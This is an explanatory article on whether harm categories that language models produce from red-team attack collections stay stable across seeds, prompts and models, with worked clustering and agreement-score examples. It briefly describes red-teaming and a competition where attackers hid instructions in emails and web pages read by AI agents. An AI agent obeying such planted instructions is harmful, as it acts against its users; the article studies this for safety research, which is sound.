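# Stability of Model-Generated Harm Categories Across Seeds, Prompts and Models

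## How a collection of attacks becomes a list of harm categories

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. According to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), the US military began it in the 1960s, in Cold War simulations meant to anticipate Soviet threats. With a language model, a red-team attack is a prompt or conversation written to make the model behave harmfully, such as by insulting someone or helping with a fraud. Developers and researchers collect thousands of these attacks.

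A large collection of attacks needs sorting before anyone can use it. One way is to have software group similar attacks and a language model, the labeller model, name each group. The result is a taxonomy, a list of harm categories that people read as an inventory of what can go wrong. Whether they should read it that way depends partly on whether repeating the procedure would give the same list. If a new random seed or a reworded prompt merges "privacy violations" into "stalking and harassment", the list depends as much on the run as on the attacks. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of this on red-team attacks, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of text.

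### Why a machine does the sorting

Anthropic released one of the few large public collections of attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from AI assistants, which produced 38,961 attacks. They asked for one topic per attack but gave only a few example topics and deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the attacks were not sorted into categories when they were collected.

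Ganguli and colleagues added harm categories after collecting the attacks. They plotted every attack on a two-dimensional map and labelled the visible clusters by hand, including a small, surprising one about animal abuse. They also had reviewers tag a random sample of 1,000 attacks, about 3% of the corpus, giving each attack up to two of 20 preset topic tags. The reviewers often chose "Other", and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of tags was unlikely to be comprehensive.

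A ready-made list misses harms its makers did not think of, while reading every attack is slow and exposes the readers to a lot of unpleasant material. Machine clustering is supposed to avoid both problems. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) ran BERTopic, a topic-modelling program, on all 38,961 attacks. It returned 38 topics and left 11,365 attacks (29%) unassigned as outliers. The researchers then assigned the topics by hand to five broad types of risk.

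*Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (2024) drew prompts from the same corpus and arrived at four clusters. This number is not fairly comparable with the 38 topics, because the paper clustered only the prompts used in its experiments and used a different clustering method. The researchers also tried only one to ten clusters, choosing the number beyond which adding more helped little, so they could not have arrived at 38.

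### From attacks to clusters

A small invented corpus makes the steps easier to follow. Twelve attackers have asked an assistant to:

1. write a joke mocking a colleague's accent
2. list insults for people from the next town
3. invent a mean nickname for a classmate
4. write a message to make an ex-partner feel guilty
5. explain how to read a partner's private messages
6. find a singer's home address
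7. find a former teacher's private phone number
8. write a fake doctor's note for a day off work
9. disguise a copied school essay
10. write a false bad review of a rival café
11. write a made-up news story about a mayor
12. argue that onion juice cures the flu

The best example of a real system with published details is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in December 2024. Anthropic built it for ordinary user conversations with Claude, not for red-team attacks, although its staff also use it to look for misuse. The company has since renamed it Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers (Anthropic, 2026).

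The **summarize** step reduces a whole conversation to a sentence or two. In Clio, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a fixed question such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" and leaves out names and other private details. The clustering uses only these answers, so the choice of question strongly affects the categories. The twelve lines above answer "What did the attacker request?" If the question had been "Who would get hurt?", the summaries of the café review and the mayor story would both have described damage to somebody's reputation, and the onion juice summary would have been quite different from either.

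**Embed.** This step converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as the text's position in space. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions. Clio uses a public embedding model that gives each summary 768 numbers.

**Reduce the dimensions (optional).** This step shortens each attack's list of numbers while keeping neighbouring attacks close together. BERTopic normally does this before clustering, using a method called UMAP that makes random choices. Clio uses UMAP only to draw a map for its users, so UMAP doesn't affect its clusters.

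The clustering step takes all the embeddings and produces a partition, a division of the corpus into groups that do not have names yet. Clio uses k-means, in which the analyst must choose k, the number of clusters. The algorithm picks k starting points, assigns every text to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until no text changes cluster. The goal is to minimise the sum of the squared distances from each text to the centre of its cluster. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, including the starting points for k-means.

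The choice of starting centres can decide which clusters k-means finds. Suppose four of the attacks are on a flat map, at the corners of a rectangle three units wide and one unit high. The hurtful ones, the nickname (3) and the message to the ex-partner (4), are on the left. The ones about private information, the partner's messages (5) and the singer's address (6), are on the right. The two that involve partners (4 and 5) are at the top. With two clusters and attacks 3 and 6 as the starting centres, k-means groups 3 with 4 and 5 with 6, and the sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is 1. Starting from 3 and 4, it groups 3 with 6 and 4 with 5. The sum is then 9, which is much worse, but the algorithm stops because every attack is already nearest to its own cluster's centre. The first result groups the attacks by what the attacker wants, and the second groups them by whether a partner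 is involved.

Analysts usually try several starts and keep the one with the lowest sum. This works well when the best partition has a clearly lower sum than the others, as in the rectangle. But Tamkin and colleagues describe real conversations as spread over "a continuous manifold", without well-separated clumps, and in such data quite different partitions can have almost the same sum. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that there is often no single best way to divide the data and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusterings, but it doesn't quantify the difference.

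Anthropic keeps Clio's values of k secret, saying they could help abusers work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. This seems a sensible precaution, but it means that nobody outside the company can repeat a Clio run exactly.

### From clusters to a taxonomy

The **name and describe** step takes a sample of a cluster's members and produces a short name and a description. In Clio, Claude 3.5 Sonnet receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 of the nearest ones from outside it, and must write a name of at most ten words that distinguishes the cluster. The outside examples help keep names specific, but they also mean that a cluster's name can change when neighbouring clusters change, even if its own members stay the same.

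The labelling step also involves chance, because Clio runs the labeller model at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, so the same cluster can get a different name on a second try.

For the twelve attacks, suppose that two runs with k set to 4 differ only in their seed, and that they end like this:

| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
| Insult or hurt other people (1, 2, 3, 4) | Mock other people (1, 2, 3) |
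| Obtain private information (5, 6, 7) | Manipulate or spy on a partner (4, 5) |
| Cheat at work or school (8, 9) | Find someone's contact details (6, 7) |
| Spread false claims (10, 11, 12) | Deceive others (8, 9, 10, 11, 12) |

Both lists are defensible, but a safety team using run B's list would probably discuss abuse between partners, while a team using run A's would have no category to prompt that discussion.

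**Merge into a hierarchy.** This step turns the list of named clusters into a tree. Clio embeds the names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to a parent and renames the parents to fit what they now contain. The process repeats for each level, and the number of categories shrinks by the same factor each time. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is the square root of 10/1,000, or one tenth, so the target for the middle level is about 100 categories. The prompt allows anything from half to one and a half times the target.

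Merging categories can hide disagreement between runs. Runs A and B both collapse into "harm to particular people" (1 to 7) and "deception" (8 to 12), so they agree completely at the top level. Merging also loses detail. In Tamkin and colleagues' example from WildChat, a public set of chat transcripts, a question about metaphysics and another about graphics-card use both end up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

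The last step assigns every attack a category from the finished list. In Clio, a conversation inherits the parents of its cluster, so it gets exactly one category at each level. Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, and for those Clio has to leave out some of the topics.

Researchers apply much the same procedure to current red-team data. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used it to sort attack techniques rather than harms. Their data came from a public competition in which attackers hid instructions in material that AI agents read, such as emails and web pages. A model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, which gave more than 150,000 descriptions. The researchers embedded these and used k-means to group them into nearly 1,000 clusters, and a labeller model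 named each cluster from ten randomly drawn members. A stronger model condensed the names into a short list. After inspecting the list, the researchers settled on 27 strategies and assigned them back to the submissions, about four to each.

The average cluster held roughly 150 descriptions, and the labeller model received about one in fifteen of them. The last step, cutting nearly 1,000 names to 27, relied on a model's judgement and then a human's, so fixing the k-means seed would not make it repeatable.

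### Letting the model propose categories directly

Another design uses no embeddings or clusters. The labeller model reads a first batch of documents or summaries and proposes categories. It then reads each later batch alongside its current list, and adds, merges or renames entries as needed. The list after the last batch is the taxonomy, and a final pass assigns each attack to an entry.

With this method, the categories can depend on the order in which the model reads the attacks. There is no k-means seed and no k, although the prompt may set a maximum number of categories. Suppose the model reads the twelve attacks four at a time. In the order given, the first batch is all insults and hurtful messages, so the model would likely create a broad "harassment" category. If shuffling puts attacks 4, 5, 9 and 12 first, the opening list might instead be "controlling a partner", "cheating at school"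 and "false health claims". The model then has to fit later attacks into those categories or broaden them.

The labeller model also has more influence on the result in this design, because it determines both the groups and their names. In Clio, replacing the naming model would not change the base clusters, since a different model writes the summaries. The hierarchy could still change, because Clio builds it from the names.

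### Where two runs can part ways

Both designs offer plenty of places for a second run to depart from the first.

| What changes | Where it enters | A possible effect on the twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Starting points of k-means; UMAP; random choice of the members that the labeller model reads | Run A becomes run B |
| Sample | Choice of attacks that go into the corpus | Without attack 5, nothing links partners to privacy |
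| Number of clusters | The value of k; target sizes in the hierarchy | With k at 2, cheating and false claims share a category |
| Prompt | Summaries, names, merging, direct proposals | A question about victims moves the café review (10) towards the nickname (3) |
| Document order | Batches in the direct-proposal design; lists inside a prompt | "Controlling a partner" exists only if 4 and 5 arrive early |
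| Labeller model | Names and hierarchy; in the direct-proposal design, the groups as well | Attacks 5, 6 and 7 become "stalking" instead of "privacy" |

The seed is easy to control because anyone can record the number. Wording is harder to control. Anthropic and its outside partners found that a poorly phrased question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and such errors are difficult to catch when nobody is allowed to read the underlying text. Clio shuffles the list of parent categories before each assignment so that those near the top aren't chosen too often, but this adds another random choice.

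"Did the second run give the same list?" is really three questions, and they can have different answers.

- **Do the same attacks end up together?** This concerns the partition alone, and one can answer it without reading a single name.
- **Do the groups get the same names?** Two runs might both put attacks 5, 6 and 7 together and call them "privacy violations" and "stalking". Or both might have a category called "deception", with two attacks in one run and five in the other.
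- **Do the names describe real kinds of harm?** No number of reruns can settle this.

The Anthropic corpus shows why the last one needs separate treatment. Ganguli and colleagues report that about 50 of the crowdworkers wrote some 80% of the attacks, and that some workers used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for a given group that starts with a given letter. Near-identical texts sit close together in any reasonable embedding, so they could well form a cluster with every seed. This stable cluster would exist because the crowdworkers earned more by finishing tasks quickly.

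## How to measure whether two taxonomies are the same

A reader can compare two lists of four categories by eye, but comparing lists of 40 or 1,000 requires a numerical measure. Many measures exist, and the choice matters a lot because the same two partitions can be similar on one measure and dissimilar on another, as Gates (2025) notes in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*.

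Developers rarely apply these measures to reruns. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 papers that proposed new neural topic models (programs that find recurring themes in a collection of texts) and found none that compared the models on stability.

### Do the same attacks end up together?

Take two more runs on the twelve attacks, this time with three clusters each. Run C groups attacks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. Run D groups 1–6, 7–9 and 10–12. A contingency table counts the attacks that each cluster of one run shares with each cluster of the other:

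| | D: 1–6 | D: 7–9 | D: 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 1–4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: 5–8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C: 9–12 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so counting the attacks that are in "cluster 2" both times would be meaningless. The usual solution is to compare which pairs of attacks each run puts together. Twelve attacks make N = 66 pairs. Run C puts P = 18 of them together, six in each cluster, and run D puts Q = 21 together (15 + 3 + 3). T = 11 pairs are together in both runs: six among attacks 1–4, three among 10–12, the pair 5 and 6, and the pair 7 and 8. Both runs separate N − P − Q + T = 38 pairs.

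The **Rand index** is the share of pairs on which the runs agree, whether they join the two attacks or separate them:

Rand index = (pairs joined in both + pairs separated in both) / N = (11 + 38) / 66 = 0.74

This score is high largely because 38 of the 49 agreements are pairs that neither run put together, and any partition with several clusters separates most pairs. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (Warrens and van der Hoef, 2019) shows that these separated pairs largely determine the Rand index, which therefore tends to fall between 0.70 and 1. The problem gets worse as the number of clusters grows. Two unrelated partitions, each with 1,000 clusters of equal size, would agree on about 99.8% of pairs.

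The **adjusted Rand index (ARI)** subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If someone kept the cluster sizes and shuffled the attacks among the clusters at random, the expected number of pairs together in both runs would be PQ/N, here 18 × 21 / 66 = 5.73. The ARI is the improvement on that number, divided by the largest improvement possible:

ARI = (T − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N) = (11 − 5.73) / (19.5 − 5.73) = 0.38

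So chance alone would produce about half of the 11 shared pairs. The same shuffling would give a Rand index of 0.58 on average, so 0.74 is much less impressive than it looks. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical partitions, about 0 for unrelated ones, and negative when the runs agree less than chance would predict. The ARI is related to Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected score that social scientists use to compare two people's labels. *Comparing Two Partitions of Non-Equal Sets of Units* (2018) notes that computing kappa on the table of pairs gives the ARI.

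**Normalized mutual information (NMI)** starts from a different question: how much does an attack's cluster in one run reveal about its cluster in the other? The entropy H of a partition measures the uncertainty about which cluster a randomly chosen attack is in. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is each cluster's share of the attacks. Applying the same formula to the cells of the contingency table gives the joint entropy H(C,D). The mutual information is I = H(C) + H(D) − H(C,D), and

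NMI = 2I / (H(C) + H(D))

With logarithms to base 2, H(C) is 1.58, H(D) is 1.50 and H(C,D) is 2.19. This makes I about 0.90 and the NMI 0.58.

**Harmonic purity** is the easiest to work out by hand. For each cluster in run C, count the members that went to the same cluster in run D, taking the largest such group. This gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 of the 12 attacks, a purity of 0.75. Starting from run D's clusters gives the inverse purity, which also happens to be 0.75. Harmonic purity is the harmonic mean of the two:

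Harmonic purity = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity) = 0.75

We can see what raises the scores on these measures by comparing run C with two useless results, one that puts all twelve attacks in a single cluster and one that puts each attack in its own cluster.

| Agreement with run C | Run D | One cluster of twelve | Twelve clusters of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
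| ARI | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| NMI | 0.58 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic purity | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

NMI ranks the twelve clusters of one above run D, although they contain no grouping at all. As *FastAMI* (2023) explains, mutual information tends to rise with the number of clusters. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this in the same way as the ARI, by subtracting the value expected under random shuffling:

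Adjusted mutual information = (I − expected I) / ((H(C) + H(D))/2 − expected I)

Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, found that NMI's biases significantly affected which algorithm looked best in their tests on networks.

For reruns, the ARI and adjusted mutual information are safer than the other three measures, and there is a case for reporting both. Gates points out that the ARI weights every pair of attacks equally, so big clusters dominate it, whereas information measures are more sensitive to small overlaps. Neither has a natural threshold for calling two taxonomies the same, and Warrens and van der Hoef consider most overall scores hard to interpret unless they are close to 0 or 1.

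Scores also depend on which level of the hierarchy is compared. The earlier runs A and B have an ARI of 0.46 at the level where each has four categories and 1 at the top level, so a paper that reports only the top level could accurately claim perfect stability.

### Pairing the categories of two runs

An ARI of 0.46 gives no clue as to which categories changed. For that, one has to decide which category in run B, if any, corresponds to each category in run A. The Jaccard index gives the overlap between two categories: the number of attacks in both, divided by the number in either. For runs A and B it gives:

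| | B: Mock other people (1–3) | B: Manipulate or spy on a partner (4, 5) | B: Find someone's contact details (6, 7) | B: Deceive others (8–12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Insult or hurt other people (1–4) | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A: Obtain private information (5–7) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A: Cheat at work or school (8, 9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A: Spread false claims (10–12) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

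One-to-one matching pairs each category with at most one category from the other taxonomy. Choosing the pair with the highest overlap first can lower the total overlap. Suppose category X overlaps 0.9 with candidate A and 0.8 with candidate B, while category Y overlaps 0.8 with A and 0.1 with B. Matching X to A leaves Y with B, for a total of 1.0, while matching X to B and Y to A gives 1.6. The Hungarian method finds the matching with the highest total.

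Here the method pairs insults with mockery, private information with contact details, and false claims with "Deceive others". Because both runs have four categories, it also pairs the remaining two, "Cheat at work or school" and "Manipulate or spy on a partner", which have an overlap of 0. The average overlap is 0.50. A pairing like this last one is an artefact, so an analyst needs to set a minimum overlap below which a category counts as unmatched.

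One-to-many matching lets several categories share a partner. Run B merged cheating and false claims into "Deceive others", so that category can reasonably match both. The average of every category's best overlap, taken in both directions, is 0.59.

In *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) chose one-to-many matching to find topics that failed to appear under other seeds, without penalising those that had only split or merged. They ran a topic model on 224,123 abstracts of academic articles about "openness" and compared each of its 80 topics with the topics from five other seeds.

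Recall, the share of a category's members found in its best match, can be high simply because the model produced few categories. If one run had a single category called "harmful requests", that category would contain all the members of every category in the other run. *How Far Have LLMs Come Toward Automated SATD Taxonomy Construction?* (2025), a study of code comments in which programmers admit to taking shortcuts, warns of this problem and therefore also calculates precision, the share of the matched category that belongs there. The "harmful requests" category would have very low precision.

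### Comparing names and definitions

Matching categories by their members works only if both runs sorted the same attacks. It also doesn't compare the category names, which may be all that a safety team reads.

Topic-modelling programs such as BERTopic describe each topic with a ranked list of words, and a simple way to compare two topics is the Jaccard index of their lists. This index ignores the order of the words, so it can be high for topics about different subjects. In an example from *How Many Topics?* (Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, 2014), the lists "album, music, best, award, win" and "sport, best, win, medal, award" share three of their seven different words, a Jaccard index of 0.43, although one topic is music and the other is sport. Greene and colleagues instead average the Jaccard indices for the top word, the top two words and so on. This gives 0.15, because the shared words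 come late in the lists.

Rank-biased overlap works on the same principle. At each depth d it takes A(d), the share of the top d words that the lists have in common, and gives it a weight that shrinks as d grows:

Rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d−1) × A(d)

The analyst chooses a value of p between 0 and 1. A smaller p puts more weight on the top words. *Repeatability is not recovery* (Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) uses ten words and a p of 0.9, and combines the mean and variance of such scores into a single Instability measure.

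All word-list measures can make runs look more different than they are. Hoyle and colleagues trained a neural topic model ten times on Wikipedia articles, with different settings, and followed a topic about storms across the runs. In the run furthest from their starting point, words such as "dvorak" (a method of estimating a cyclone's strength) and "southwestward" had replaced "storm" and "hurricane". Hardly any of the words matched, but a person would still recognise that the topic was about weather.

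A labeller model writes names and definitions rather than word lists, so the usual approach is to embed these texts and calculate their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which concerns customer feedback, does this for names. It discards every pair of themes with a similarity below 0.82, then finds the one-to-one matching with the most pairs, using total similarity to break ties. With M matched pairs between runs of K₁ and K₂ themes, the result is

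Theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

which is 0 when every theme has a partner and 1 when none has. *Auto-TA* (2025), on the analysis of interviews, instead averages each theme's highest cosine similarity in both directions, which allows one-to-many matches.

Two categories can match by name but not by members, or the reverse. The two "deception" categories from the earlier examples (attacks 8 and 9 against 8 to 12) have identical names but a Jaccard index of 0.40, while "privacy violations" and "stalking" have a Jaccard index of 1, though the similarity of their names might well fall below the threshold. Matching names would mislead someone who counts attacks per category, and matching members would mislead someone who uses the list to plan new tests. It makes sense to calculate both scores for every pair and report where they conflict. The study of programmers' comments keeps them separate.

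Embedding the definitions along with the names should help distinguish two categories that are both called "deception", since one definition would mention schoolwork and the other false news. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* uses names alone, on the grounds that people work with the named category. Definitions also tend to share stock phrases. If they all begin "The attacker asks the assistant to", unrelated categories may look more alike than they should.

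### Choices that can inflate a score

The similarity threshold is the easiest setting to abuse, even unintentionally. For the overlaps between runs A and B, a minimum of 0.5 matches three pairs and gives a churn of 0.25. If the minimum is 0.7, only the insults match and churn is 0.75. An analyst who picks a threshold after trying several can report almost any degree of stability. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* fixes its threshold and embedding model for the main analysis, then repeats it with other thresholds to see whether its ranking of results depends on the choice.

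One also cannot simply borrow a threshold from another paper. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) treats cosine similarities of mostly 0.78 to 0.91 between runs as a sign of strong consistency, while *Same Feedback, Different Answer* would reject a pair of names at 0.81. These numbers describe different things, and cosine values from different embedding models are not on a common scale. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis, identifies this as an obstacle to comparing results across papers.

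The number of categories also affects the scores. If one run returns four categories and the other eight, churn cannot fall below 0.33, even if all four have close matches. Other measures favour long lists. In tests of *TaxoAlign* (2025), a system that builds taxonomies of research papers, one variant sometimes got better scores for matching phrases mainly because it generated larger trees. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026), on software engineering, reports a ratio of category counts alongside its similarity scores, which is an easy precaution.

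Outliers can have an even bigger effect. Suppose the clustering program leaves attacks 5 and 6 unassigned in run C and attack 9 unassigned in run D. Both runs group the remaining nine attacks identically, as 1–4, 7–8 and 10–12. Dropping the outliers therefore raises the ARI from 0.38 to 1. Treating each outlier as a cluster of one gives 0.51.

This worry is realistic for red-team data. In the study by Harandizadeh and colleagues, BERTopic left 29% of Anthropic's attacks unassigned. If a second run independently left out another 29%, only about half the attacks would have a cluster in both runs, and those would probably be the easier ones to sort. At a minimum, a stability score needs to come with the share of attacks it covers.

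### Losing one small category

Even a careful score for the whole taxonomy can fail to reflect the most important change. For example, one run might sort 10,000 attacks into nine categories of 1,100 each and a tenth, on animal abuse, of 100. A second run might find the same nine categories but spread the 100 animal-abuse attacks evenly among them. The ARI between the runs would be 0.99 and the NMI 0.98, even though the animal-abuse category has disappeared.

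A category's influence on the adjusted Rand index (ARI) grows with the number of pairs it contains, which increases roughly with the square of its size. A category of 1,100 attacks has about 600,000 pairs, and one of 100 has 4,950. Warrens and van der Hoef constructed a more extreme case with 1,056 objects in four clusters of 200 and sixteen clusters of 16. The ARI was 0.97 when the four large clusters stayed the same and no two members of any small cluster stayed together, but 0.14 when they scrambled the large clusters and kept all sixteen small ones intact. This weighting is wrong for red teaming, because a large category may only show something already known, such as that attackers ask for insults, while a small one may be the only sign of a harm that nobody had thought of.

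Warrens and van der Hoef suggest calculating, for each cluster, the share of its pairs that stay together in the other run. This share is only 0.10 in the animal-abuse example, which clearly shows the loss. But it would have been 1 if a single larger category had absorbed all 100 attacks. The Jaccard index detects the loss in both cases, because it also falls when the matching category contains many other attacks. If the larger category had contained 1,100 other attacks, the index would have been 100/1,200, or 0.08.

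With more than two runs, one can give every category a **reappearance rate**:

Reappearance rate = other runs that contain a matching category / all other runs

Here, two categories match if their Jaccard index is above a threshold fixed in advance and, ideally, their names are also similar. Several fields already use 0.7 as the threshold for overlap in members. *The effect of measurement error on clustering algorithms* (2020), following the statistician Christian Hennig, calls a cluster stable if its Jaccard index averages more than 0.7 over 50 random resamples of the data. This is fairly strict, because two categories of 100 attacks each must share at least 83 attacks to match.

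A category that comes back perfectly in seven runs out of ten and vanishes in the other three can have the same average, 0.7, as one that comes back every time with boundaries that only partly match. The rate distinguishes these cases, which the safety team would want to treat differently because the first category might be missing from the one taxonomy the team has.

*Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) is a good example of how to report this. It clusters 8,808 urban areas into 17 growth patterns, repeats the clustering on 100 resamples, and reports each pattern's average Jaccard index and the percentage of resamples in which the index exceeded 0.70. The average exceeded 0.70 for 11 of the 17 patterns. One-to-one matching occasionally failed for the smallest groups, so a low percentage for a small category may reflect a matching error and is worth checking by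 hand.

When one run is the reference, categories missing from it never get a rate. With run A as the reference, for example, "Manipulate or spy on a partner" goes unmeasured. *A comprehensive cluster census of Orion* (2026), which looks for groups of stars, avoids this by pooling the clusters from ten runs with different seeds and linking those that overlap. It then sorts them by how many runs they appear in, from "Bedrock" clusters (all ten) to "Singletons" (one).

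The astronomers calculate a star's membership in a cluster separately, as the share of the cluster's appearances that include the star. A star can therefore have 100% membership in a cluster that rarely appears. In red teaming, attacks 4 and 5 might belong together whenever a partner-abuse category appears, even if that category appears in only three of ten runs.

Ten independent runs give only a rough estimate of how often a category reappears. If it reappears in seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 35% to 93%. A low rate also doesn't prove that a category is spurious. Paris and colleagues excluded eight topics with stability scores below 0.63 from their analysis, and one of them, which scored 0.55, was about open globe injuries, a well-known kind of eye wound.

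## Effects of random seeds and clustering settings

Two clustering runs with the same embeddings and settings can produce different clusters if their seeds differ. The choice of seed is arbitrary, so any difference it makes is noise. But people choose settings such as the number of clusters for a reason. Someone who asks for 40 categories wants more detail than someone who asks for four, so their lists can differ without either being unreliable. In many comparisons between published taxonomies, both the seeds and the settings differ, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

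### Starting points in k-means

In the earlier example of four attacks at the corners of a rectangle, k-means ended with a sum of squared distances of either 1 or 9, depending on its starting centres. Of the six possible pairs of attacks to start from, the two pairs on the short sides lead to the bad partition, with a sum of 9. A program that picks a pair at random gets the bad partition one time in three. If it tries ten random starts and keeps the lowest sum, the chance of a bad result falls to (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000.

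A popular refinement, k-means++, picks the first centre at random, then picks each later one with probability proportional to a text's squared distance from the nearest existing centre. From any corner of the rectangle, the squared distances to the other three are 1, 9 and 10, so the chance of picking the nearest corner as the second centre is 1/20.

Starting points matter much more when there are many clusters. If a corpus consists of 100 equally large, well-separated groups and k-means starts from 100 randomly chosen attacks, on average about 37 groups will contain no starting centre (100 × 0.99^100), while others will contain two or more. Centres rarely cross the gap to a group that has none, so the algorithm merges some real groups and splits others, and the seed determines which. The chance that every group gets exactly one starting centre is 100!/100^100, or about 1 in 10^42. K-means++,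 which spreads out the starting centres, helps a lot, but with hundreds of clusters it still tends to miss a few groups.

More restarts don't help if several partitions are equally good. For example, the twelve attacks could be evenly spaced around a circle, each a little different in meaning from its neighbours. With k set to 3, the best partitions cut the circle into three arcs of four attacks. The four ways to do this all have the same sum of squared distances, so k-means can't rank one above another. But the ARI between two of these partitions is only 0.31 if their cuts are one place apart, and 0.08 if they are two places apart.

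Real texts seem to have some of this character. Egger (2026), in *TriTopic*, compared four topic-modelling methods, including one of his own, on news articles, newsgroup posts and scientific abstracts. One of his measures was the silhouette score, which for each text is

Silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and about 0 for texts on a boundary. The best method averaged 0.063. Some of this is due to the design, since Egger deliberately tried numbers of topics that didn't fit the data, and scores tend to be low when embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. Still, these were standard test collections that people had already sorted into categories, and there is little reason to expect red-team attacks to be tidier.

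### Random layouts and density

After UMAP, BERTopic normally uses a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN instead of k-means.

UMAP links each text to its nearest neighbours, often 15 of them. It then places the texts in a space with only a few dimensions and repeatedly adjusts their positions, pulling linked texts together and pushing each text away from randomly chosen others. Because these choices are random and the initial layout is partly random, a different seed gives a different arrangement. Close neighbours mostly stay close, but the gaps between groups and how tightly each group is packed change more.

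HDBSCAN itself has no random starting points and returns the same clusters whenever it gets the same positions. But it looks for dense regions, and UMAP's random choices affect density. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each text, it measures the distance to the m-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. This is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones.
2. It redefines the distance between texts a and b as max(core distance of a, core distance of b, distance from a to b). This moves texts in sparse regions further from everything else.
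3. It links all the texts, then gradually lowers a threshold and cuts every link longer than the threshold. If a group breaks into two parts that both reach the minimum cluster size, they become new clusters. If one part is too small, its texts simply drop out.
4. It scores each cluster by how many texts it holds and over how wide a range of thresholds. It then keeps either the larger cluster or the parts it broke into, whichever score higher. Texts outside the chosen clusters become outliers.

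Steps 3 and 4 can turn a tiny shift into a large change. For example, with a minimum cluster size of three, the three attacks on private information (5, 6 and 7) can form a category. If a new seed moves attack 5, on reading a partner's messages, towards the hurtful message to an ex-partner (4), attacks 6 and 7 are too few to form a cluster. The privacy category then disappears, although 6 and 7 are as close together as before. Step 4 keeps a cluster with a score of 10.1 over two parts with a combined score of 10.0, so a slight change in density can split one category into two.

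Several of Harandizadeh and colleagues' topics look vulnerable to a change in the UMAP layout. They set the minimum cluster size to 150, and their smallest topic, on stabbing, had 152 attacks. The next smallest were kidnapping (166), offensive terms starting with a given letter (172), and Russia and Ukraine (192). If another layout had separated three of the stabbing attacks from the rest, the remaining 149 could not have formed a topic. Harandizadeh and colleagues list their UMAP and HDBSCAN settings in detail but give no seed, so someone using the same settings might not get 38 topics.

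### Experiments that change only the seed

Hoyle and colleagues made the most careful measurements, using 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills and 14,000 Wikipedia articles. They tested one classical topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), and four neural ones. LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The neural models estimate similar quantities with neural networks.

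They trained each model ten times with fixed settings and different seeds. In a separate experiment, they trained each model ten times with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate, while keeping the number of topics the same. For every pair of runs, they matched the topics one to one and calculated the average distance between matched topics, using a version of rank-biased overlap in which 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no overlap. They did this for each topic's ranking of words and again for its ranking of documents. These are the results for the bills with 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words:

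| Model | Words, new seed | Words, new settings | Documents, new seed | Documents, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (MALLET program) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| SCHOLAR with knowledge distillation | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Contextualized Topic Model | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

LDA had the most stable word lists, and changing the settings along with the seed made little difference. For SCHOLAR, changing the settings too raised the distance from 0.47 to 0.76, so a test that varied only the seed would have missed much of the instability. However, for the runs with fixed settings, the researchers used the settings that had best matched human categories on the other collection, so these runs may have been more stable partly because their settings were good.

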